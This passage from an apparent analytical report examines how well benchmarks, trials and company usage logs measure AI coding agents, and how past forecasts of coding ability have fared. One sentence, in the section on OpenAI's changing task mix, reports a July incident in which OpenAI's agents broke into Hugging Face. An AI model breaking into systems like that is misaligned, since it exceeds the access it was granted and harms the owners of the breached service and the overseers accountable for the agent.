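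In the 2023 Copilot experiment, Peng and colleagues set one familiar exercise with visible tests. Bennett and colleagues instead used an internal application whose code had never been online, and participants could not see the tests. The researchers also dropped any task that the best available model solved at its first attempt, so the experiment should show what people and AI can do together on work that AI can't simply finish alone. Each participant got half of their tasks as precise specifications. For the other half, they had to work out what to build from an interview with a colleague who doesn't program.

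This design also avoids the problem that spoiled METR's second trial. The company removed everyone's AI tools in advance, and employees learned their group only when they logged in, so nobody could stay away to avoid working by hand. But the result will cover one day's work in unfamiliar code, where AI probably has the greatest advantage, so it won't replace METR's measurement of experts in their own projects.

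### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Part of the gap between benchmark scores and working speed may come from how benchmarks grade code. SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up set of real bug reports, counts a fix as correct if it passes a set of tests. In a real project, someone responsible for the code also has to accept the fix.

METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 fixes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. About nine in ten had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They had to accept it or request changes, as they would in normal work.

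The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had originally accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much reviewers disagree even about good code. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than under automatic grading.

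Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the reported problem even though the tests passed. Bad style may matter less than maintainers think. Borg (2025) found no significant difference in how easily developers could extend a web application that others had written with AI assistants and one written without them. But people had supervised the AI in that experiment, and style doesn't explain the fixes that failed to work.

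OpenAI points out that the tests can also reject valid fixes. METR checked 27 of the bugs for this and found only one case, so on these projects the tests were far more often too lenient than too strict.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt each, whereas people usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers did not require the agents to write new tests, though a real project normally would.

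METR then calculated time horizons from both sets of verdicts:

| Model | 50% horizon, by tests | 50% horizon, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures are rough, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, automatic grading gives a horizon about seven times longer than the maintainers' standard does, a difference of 2.8 doublings. If that factor were the same for every model, switching to the maintainers' standard would delay forecast dates without changing the growth rate. The delay would be about 20 months with a doubling time of 212 days, or 10 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

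If the factor is growing, a trend based on automatic scoring also rises too fast. The maintainers' scores improved more slowly than the automatic ones, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error is 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. So there is good evidence that automatic scoring overstates how much usable work agents can do, but hardly any on whether it overstates how fast they are improving. The newest model in the test dates from September 2025, so later models may do better with maintainers.

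### Cause at one date

A randomized trial can establish that AI caused a change in speed, which a benchmark or survey cannot do. METR's random assignment makes it unlikely that the developers' skill or the difficulty of their tasks explains the 19% slowdown. But the result applies to one group of developers using the tools of one period.

Two such results are a poor basis for estimating a growth rate. Tasks took 119% as long with AI as without in METR's first trial, and 82% as long in the later trial for the ten developers who returned. Given the intervals around these estimates, the change could be anything from a slight worsening (102% to 109%) to a fall of more than half (139% to 62%). The pay and the choice of tasks also changed between the trials. AI can also improve during a single trial. METR collected data for its first one over about five months, long enough for the best time horizon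 to more than double if it doubles every 131 days.

Time saved on a fixed task also has a limit, so it can't keep doubling as a time horizon can. If a developer spends half an hour of a two-hour job deciding what to do and checking the result, an agent that did everything else instantly would cut the time by 75%. Agents could then progress from day-long tasks to month-long ones without saving that developer any more time.

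## How agents perform in real use

Controlled trials need developers who will do some of their work without AI, and METR found that such developers were becoming hard to recruit. Records of ordinary work avoid this problem because a company can review what its staff asked agents to do and count how many tasks were completed. Without a comparison group, the company can't use these records to measure how much time AI saved, but they include the messy, poorly explained tasks that benchmarks leave out.

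### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers handed over

The fullest records come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which covers the company's own research staff. An earlier *Research acceleration* report, from 6 September, explains the basic method. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether coding agents had succeeded or failed at the tasks researchers gave them. The company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It then sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long each would have taken a person, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

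Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Finishing a task without human intervention is a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% that agents finished alone would be less than half of their successes, and their total success rate, including tasks where humans intervened, would be over 70%. This is only a rough estimate, since OpenAI updated its method between the two reports.

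Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. The underlying figure is that agents succeeded without intervention on 25% of tasks, and people presumably rescued some of the other 75%. The success rates with and without human help both matter to a founder selling a tool that a programmer supervises, but only the unaided rate matters for a product that runs overnight with nobody watching.

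### Checking a training run and writing inference code

From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving. This code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

This looks like uneven capability, where agents do well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find no harder. OpenAI calls it a "jagged frontier". The two percentages don't quite establish it, though, because the two kinds of task may differ in length, and agents do worse on long tasks of every kind. Checking on a training run may take ten minutes, while changing the serving code could take days.

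In interviews reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's staff criticized a different weakness, the agents' research judgment, and complained of "AI slop". They said people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

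For a startup, the breakdown by task is more useful than the average. A monitoring tool might usually work while an agent for writing inference code usually needs help, even if both use the same model.

### When the tasks change along with the agents

The unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but the agents may not have improved by that much. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

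Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks in March, the overall success rate is 0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25%, or about 30%. If monitoring makes up 40% in October, the overall rate is about 47%, an increase of more than half, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task.

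Something like this may have happened. The September report sorted agents' written output by type of work and found that monitoring and technical help grew notably between January and August, though writing code for research and infrastructure also grew. The mix also changed for other reasons. Work on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute rise of any research area OpenAI tracked. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

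Changes in delegation can also hide progress. As researchers come to trust agents, they hand over harder work, and OpenAI found that they delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still be vaguer or harder than a three-hour task in March. In that case, the agents improved more than the doubling suggests.

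OpenAI could separate these effects by calculating the monthly success rate for each kind of work and then averaging those rates with fixed weights, as statisticians do when they compare death rates between countries with different age structures. A better method would be to give every new model the same sample of old requests, which would in effect be a benchmark with tasks drawn from real work.

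### Benchmark horizons and horizons at work

Naam used these records, and similar ones from Google, to estimate that extrapolated benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as horizons at work for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The comparison uses 80% horizons and models with matching ECI scores. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

Naam also compares both companies with the best model available from any lab on 1 September. That model's extrapolated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons at work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

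Google's data, released with its model Gemini 4 Argon, closely agree with OpenAI's. Because the two companies have different models and staff, the short horizons are less likely to come from a quirk in OpenAI's records. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved. Complaints about the model in ordinary use are weaker evidence, because *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reported them a day after Google unveiled Gemini 4, when hardly anyone could have used it for long.

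OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check on Naam's 12 minutes. METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope β, so two success rates are enough to determine it. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two bands are 2.83 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.66 hours for the longer ones. These are one doubling apart, so β is the difference between the natural logarithms of the odds of success. In October the odds were 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 for the shorter tasks and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 for the longer ones, so β is about 0.46.

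| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so the very short horizon at work is not an artifact of the calculation. But the growth rate in the table depends heavily on the choice of success rate. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is faster than METR's original trend of seven months but slower than its latest figure of 3.6. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third over the same period. The 50% horizon therefore suggests that agents at work are improving about as fast as benchmarks indicate, while the 80% horizon supports Naam's view that the gap between the two is widening quickly.

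The 80% horizon is also much less certain, because calculating it requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would have been almost unchanged at 2 hours 21 minutes, but the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, a doubling instead of near-stagnation. Changes in delegation could also easily distort Naam's own five-month series.

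### How much of the gap the replies explain

Without the ECI, the gap between benchmark and real-use time horizons is smaller, but it is still more than four doublings. Critics have objected that the ECI is a poor way to estimate time horizons, since its past relationship with them may not hold for the strongest models. METR's November tasks gave recent models such as GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week. The corresponding figure from OpenAI's October data is 2 hours 13 minutes, so the benchmark horizon is about 18 times as long. This comparison assumes that OpenAI's researchers were using models of roughly the same strength.

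Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that those two companies' records understate what the best agents can do. This could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare each company with the best model from any lab. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare models with the same ECI scores. If both of OpenAI's ratios are based on the 12-minute horizon, a model with the same ECI score as OpenAI's would have an extrapolated horizon of about 6.6 hours, and the best model's lead accounts for the remaining factor of four.

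Anthropic's agents might still do better at work than their benchmark scores suggest, but Anthropic has not released comparable data, and Naam criticizes it for this. It has published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the time they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A share of work can't be converted into a success rate or a length of time that agents can work unaided.

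The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there, or to get a result from an idea that doesn't work. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but real work can still include them. If 20% of the delegated tasks were impossible, October's success rates on the possible ones would have been 57.5% and 43.75% instead of 46% and 35%. The same calculation then gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16, so this correction alone would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12.

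The 20% share of impossible tasks is a made-up figure. For some kinds of work the real share can't be much higher, since agents succeeded on 79% of the monitoring tasks. Impossible tasks particularly affect an 80% horizon. If they make up more than a fifth of tasks at every length, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

The most important reply is that benchmark tasks and real tasks differ, partly in the kind of work they involve. Within one company, the odds of success on monitoring were about 11 times those on inference code. With the October value of β, making a task about 40 times as long would lower the odds by the same factor. The difference between these two kinds of work is therefore about as large as the whole gap between benchmarks and real use.

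METR's task lengths reflect how long a task takes skilled people who are new to the code. On a few issues, these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a task it records as one hour could count as five hours or more by METR's measure.

The standard of success also differs. When METR used maintainers' judgment instead of automatic tests, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to about a seventh of its previous length. Multiplying this factor of seven by the smallest familiarity factor, five, gives 35, which would be enough to account for Naam's ratio at OpenAI. Both factors come from small samples and may not carry over to newer models, so the match is partly luck. Still, the match means that METR's and OpenAI's measurements can both be right.

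Naam largely agrees that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, but disagrees about what follows, concluding that the charts are wrong about both present ability and future growth. The evidence supports the criticism of present ability well if one reads a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can be trusted with at work. The evidence for the criticism of future growth is much weaker, since the 50% horizon at OpenAI grew at a respectable pace.

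A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, which is about 18 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months and almost three years if it is seven months. If the gap is widening, the delay has no fixed length, and knowing when a benchmark horizon will reach 40 hours would not help a founder much in planning a product that has to finish a week of unsupervised work in a customer's own code.

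### What logs and benchmarks leave out

Usage logs record what agents cost when people use them all day, which no benchmark measures. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at outside customers' prices, up 62% from September. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. EconoTimes notes that the rise may partly reflect a move to more expensive models. At the median rate, a startup paying list prices would spend about $50,000 a month on agents for each researcher.

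On average, each researcher's agents ran for a combined total of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. Running time doesn't measure output, because it includes hours in which an agent makes no progress. The September report offers more persuasive signs that the agents were useful. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI knew of no other human help channel that had taken over the questions.

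Logs from outside the labs show people asking agents for longer pieces of work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analyse Codex use with an automated pipeline that protects users' privacy. They found that the share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year, and fastest among people who were not software developers.

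These figures measure demand, and a user who asks for a day's work may not get it. The user population also changed during the study, as use grew rapidly outside software development. Still, founders can use the figures to learn what customers are ready to try, which they can't learn from a benchmark.

Logs only cover tasks that people delegated to agents. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced up to August. This may be because agents are bad at planning, or because researchers enjoy it and keep it for themselves, and the logs would look the same in either case. A benchmark can settle such a question, because agents are tested on the task whether or not anyone would choose to delegate it.

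A benchmark also gives every model the same tasks, so changes in what people ask for can't cause its trend. Outsiders can run a public benchmark on models from several companies, whereas a lab keeps its own staff's records private and decides which statistics to release. The best evidence about when agents will be ready for a particular job would combine the two approaches. Agents would attempt a fixed set of real past tasks from that job, and someone who knows the work would judge the results.

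### From commits to releases

A completed task is several steps away from software that people use. Programmers save their changes in small batches called commits. Many commits make up a project, and developers publish a release so that other people can use it. Demirer and colleagues (2026) studied how the use of AI coding tools relates to each of these stages. According to a summary by Malo and colleagues, the gains were smaller for projects and releases than for commits. Demirer and colleagues also found more new applications in software marketplaces, but no corresponding rise in total application use.

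The gains may shrink because agents speed up some stages of development much more than others. Suppose a team doubles its commits but can review and test only 20% more than before. Its releases can then grow by only about 20%, and the rest of the new code waits in a queue. A better coding agent would lengthen the queue, while an agent that reviewed code reliably would shorten it. There may also be too few users for all the new applications, and better coding would not fix that.

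The extra code can also cause problems later. He and colleagues (2026) found that developers gained speed at first, but the complexity of the code rose and stayed high. Complex code is harder to understand and change, so slower work later may offset part of the early gain. Song and colleagues (2026) found that open-source projects using an AI assistant received more contributions but also needed more coordination. A company that measures its agents by output in the first month would miss both effects.

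These studies follow real projects, so they capture consequences that a one-day experiment can't. But developers usually decide for themselves whether to use AI, and teams that adopt it early may differ from other teams in ways that also affect their output. The tools have also changed quickly. A lasting rise in code complexity under one generation of agents may not recur if the next generation is better at tidying code, or if people start asking agents to tidy it.

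Acceptance by other people is a better sign of code quality than the number of commits, but it is not proof. Watanabe and colleagues (2025) found that maintainers merge many pull requests written with the help of agents. Malo and colleagues point out that a merged change does not show that the whole product is reliable. They also describe a physicist who supervised a coding agent working on the scientific software CLAX-PT. The code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed a physically invalid calculation that a programmer without training in physics could have released.

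Large business systems present a different difficulty because their many components have to work together. Ren and colleagues (2026) found with their benchmark, SaaSBench, that agents still struggle to configure and integrate these components. An agent could write each component well and still leave a customer without a working system.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects such bottlenecks to persist. He argues that AI already writes nearly all of the code at many companies, yet they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. In his view, AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People still have to do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks, so they continue to limit the overall pace.

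Narayanan applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's figures on research. Anthropic sorts the work by level of automation, and the share at the highest level, which appears to mean full autonomy on a task, was still 0%. Narayanan predicts that even if AI could do every specified task, most jobs would not change abruptly.

The software precedent supports this prediction only for agents that need someone to define each task. Narayanan concedes that the precedent is no guarantee, and agents have already taken over some of the work around a task, such as the searching and testing that autocomplete left to the programmer. A startup that builds for the next model is betting that agents will take over more of this work, so it needs more than rising success on the tasks people already delegate.

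## How past forecasts of coding ability have turned out

Anyone who designs a product for the next model relies on a forecast, and people have published enough forecasts with specific dates to check how they turn out. Most forecasts about 2025 were too high, while most about 2026 have been too low. The table compares the main forecasts with results as of early December 2026. For recent time horizons, it uses the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November, on which the best models reached a horizon of about a work week.

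| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Too early for code in general |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI makes research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Plausibly right at Anthropic |
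| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Not yet due, but its authors now expect it later |
| Ryan Greenblatt, early 2025 | An 8-hour horizon is plausible by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Ryan Greenblatt, August 2025 | Two-week tasks around the start of 2028 | Ahead of schedule, with one-week tasks in 2026 |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | An AI research intern by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
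| METR staff, late 2025 | By the end of 2026, a 68% chance of passing 16 hours and 29% of passing 32 | Models passed both |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Too low, at about 40 hours by November |
| Ajeya Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Not reached by November |
| Timothy Lee, April 2026 | Week-long tasks some time in 2027 | Reached in 2026 |
| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | Week-long tasks around December 2026, if the recent trend continues | Reached by November |

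A forecast can get the growth rate wrong, predict a number that doesn't reflect the ability people care about, or be right about the ability but wrong about how soon people will use it. These mistakes need different corrections, so a single count of hits and misses isn't very informative.

### Wrong about the rate

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Anthropic had released it in November 2025, about 400 days before the end of 2026, so the forecast depended almost entirely on the doubling time:

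- At 212 days per doubling, 5 × 2^(400/212) is about 18.5 hours.
- At 129 days per doubling, 5 × 2^(400/129) is about 43 hours.

Cotra chose 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Cotra started from the trend since 2019 and raised the result somewhat because it was unclear whether growth had sped up. Going from five hours to 24 in 400 days implies a doubling time of 177 days. Reaching 40 hours in the same period would imply 133 days, almost exactly the doubling time since 2023 that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave two weeks later.

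On 5 March, Cotra withdrew the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours. To go from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of December, the time horizon would have to double every 108 days, which is close to the doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) that METR reported in November.

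That guess may be slightly too high. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours when OpenAI released it in September, one more doubling would raise the record to about 80 hours by the end of the year. But the November tasks differ from those Cotra was forecasting, so the 40-hour figure is weaker evidence against the January forecast than the measured doubling time is.

METR's own staff made similar predictions. In a rough poll in late 2025, when the longest measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, a dozen of them gave an average chance of 68% that the record would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026. Ten gave an average chance of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. These answers imply a median forecast a little above 20 hours. The record did pass 32 hours, which is not a serious error for a forecast that gave it a 29% chance, but a founder who had seen only the median would have planned for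 about half the horizon METR measured. The staff also thought there was about a 40% chance that METR would have no comparable figure to report by the end of 2026, and METR did have to add much longer tasks to get one.

A disappointing few months can also make forecasters too cautious. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that labs might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. After GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes, Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Greenblatt also expected horizons to double roughly every 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, models would have reached a 40-hour horizon in July 2027, but they reached it about ten months earlier.

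A reader asked at the time whether this was too large an update from one model's release. In hindsight it probably was, at least for the growth of time horizons. Greenblatt reasonably argued, though, that the fast growth in 2025 might have been a single jump with the release of o3, followed by progress at the old rate.

The early 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of computing budgets. METR's November figures don't show a slowdown yet, but the forecast period has another year left.

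### A trend tested on later models

These forecasts all involved personal judgment. Malo and colleagues ran a more mechanical test, fitting an exponential to the horizons of leading models released in 2023 and 2024 and comparing it with leading models released later. All eight later models had longer horizons than the trend predicted. The median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6, or 1.85 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, the typical model was about eight months ahead of the trend.

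Malo and colleagues warn that the choice of models, changes in the mix of tasks and the measurements may have affected the result. The fact that all eight later models were above the old trend is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one lasting jump in ability would put them all there.

The early trend was fitted to models with horizons of roughly 4 to 40 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model needs unusually little extra ability to extend its horizon between 2 and 30 minutes, so the trend should have been too steep, yet later models still exceeded it.

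Malo and colleagues also extrapolated the two trends. The trend since 2023 reaches 40-hour tasks around December 2026, and the trend since 2019 reaches them in November 2027. For month-long tasks (167 hours), the dates are September 2027 and November 2028, or September 2028 and August 2030 if a product needs an 80% success rate. METR's November result favours the faster trend, but it doesn't establish which one will hold for another year.

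### How errors grow with distance

Older technologies show how far one can usually trust an extrapolated trend. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses cost histories for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. Farmer and Lafond chose various past dates, forecast later costs from the five yearly changes before each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

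In their model, the logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by a steady amount μ plus a random shock n:

**y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)**

The shocks are permanent, so after one unusually good year, costs stay below the old trend unless a bad year cancels the gain. If time horizons behave the same way, a single jump in early 2025 could explain why all eight later models beat the earlier trend.

To forecast, Farmer and Lafond extend the latest value at the average past rate. If they estimate that rate from m past steps and forecast τ steps ahead, the expected squared error is

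**K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)**

where K is the estimated size of a typical shock. The term τ comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the true rate were known. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the rate, an error that matters more the further one extends the line. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that distance, a wrong rate causes most of the error.

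The three and a half years from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 contain only three full yearly steps, and the formula requires more than three. They contain seven half-year steps. The table shows the typical error, as a multiple of K, for seven past steps and for 33, the number of yearly steps Farmer and Lafond used for solar panels.

| Forecast distance | Error with 7 past steps | Error with 33 past steps |
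|---|---|---|
| 2 steps (one year) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 steps (two years) | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 7 steps (three and a half years) | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Suppose the typical half-year shock to time horizons is half a doubling, which is an invented figure. A two-year forecast based on seven past half-year steps would then typically miss by about 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.9. At 129 days per doubling, the predicted date when agents can do a given job would be off by about six and a half months. A startup with two years of funding would have used over a quarter of it in that time.

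The true error could well be larger. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tended to be followed by others in the same direction, and a model that ignored this predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. On average, the typical yearly shock was about three quarters as large as the yearly improvement. For a horizon that doubles every 129 days, the typical shock would be about two doublings a year, roughly three times the noise in the invented example. But horizons have grown much faster than any of the 53 technologies improved, so this pattern may not hold for them. The data also measured costs, which may behave differently from abilities.

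Forecasts improved as they used more history, up to the 16 years in the main comparison. That would normally be a reason to prefer the long trend, but it would have been bad advice for 2026. The trend since 2019 gave a time horizon of 18.5 hours for the end of the year, while the trend since 2023 gave 43. A recent trend does rest on less data, though. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR had only six data points when it first suggested, in March 2025, that horizons might be doubling every three to five months.

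### Wrong about the measure

*AI 2027* contains several predictions whose accuracy depends on how it is measured, and its authors have publicly graded many of them. One author, Eli Lifland, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. The grades therefore compare reality with one detailed story rather than with every author's beliefs.

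AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the numerical measures in AI 2027 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also overestimated progress on the benchmark, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual score was 81%. Since gains shrink near the top of this benchmark, these misses don't show that agents in general improved slowly.

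The accuracy of the scenario's time-horizon forecast depends on which version is used. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the originally published curve, which contained an error.

The authors also graded AI's contribution to research as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of where it started. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, came out after the scenario. The authors now think AI helped about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally believed it did at the beginning of the year. In one reply, AI Futures Project called the grade arguably too harsh.

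The scenario also predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will make research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast. That looks plausible for Anthropic, since METR estimates that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast and that AI caused most of the increase. The 80% horizon that the authors' model predicts for the same date, about three work weeks or 120 hours, looks less likely. The longest 80% horizon on METR's older tasks was 3.1 hours, for a model released in April. It would have to double about every seven weeks to reach 120 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 17 hours.

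In mid-2026, AI Futures Project raised its grade for actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. It had also removed older predictions from the list it was grading, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so some of the increase may come from grading different predictions.

AI Futures Project's forecast timelines lengthened during 2025 and shortened in early 2026. Their main milestone is now the "automated coder", AI so useful that a company developing it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The next update shortened the timelines slightly further. A third forecaster, identified as Brendan, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030.

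In that update, the authors gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They find it hard to say what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In the simplest version of their method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

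**5 × log2((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months**

which from mid-2026 gives spring 2028. But nobody has measured the current uplift well. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly a lower bound, based on METR's second trial, while an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. If the other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 4 shortens the wait to 13 months and 1.04 lengthens it to 44. Switching to a more relevant measure has thus made the starting point much less certain.

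Whether OpenAI met its target of building an AI research intern depends even more on wording. Altman first set the target in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks of a few days. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the goal, it defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

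By that definition, OpenAI probably did meet its target, since a system that "can" do such tasks may still fail most of them. But OpenAI hasn't shown that the intern is autonomous, since people had to step in for over half of the agents' successes on much shorter tasks. Based on a curve fitted to OpenAI's later October figures, agents would finish only about 17% of three-day tasks unaided. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result.

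OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be equally hard to score unless the company says beforehand which tasks the system must complete and how often it must succeed.

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 could lead to a similar argument. Redwood Research quotes the company's definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Agents could meet that standard on questions with checkable answers and still fall short of it when choosing which questions to study.

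Time horizons depend on the choice of tasks in the same way. In March, Cotra thought agents already had time horizons above 100 hours on some extremely well-specified tasks. They had written a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. A startup whose customers can specify work that precisely may launch well before METR's trend suggests, while others may have to wait much longer.

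### Right about the ability, wrong about its use

In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. Malo and colleagues counted 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. If AI had been writing 90% of code in September 2025, its share could hardly have grown. Total output also grew, and crediting the tool is optional, but such a large rise still makes it very unlikely that the prediction was true of public code.

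Narayanan has since described AI as writing nearly all of the code at many companies, so Amodei may have been right about what was coming but wrong about how quickly it would spread. Agents also improved greatly after the deadline, so the mistake was not only about adoption. There is also no agreed way to measure how much code AI writes. For example, agents were instructed to work autonomously on the Craft suite, which offers open-source replacements for commercial programs such as Photoshop and Excel, but only 61% of its commits carry an AI credit.

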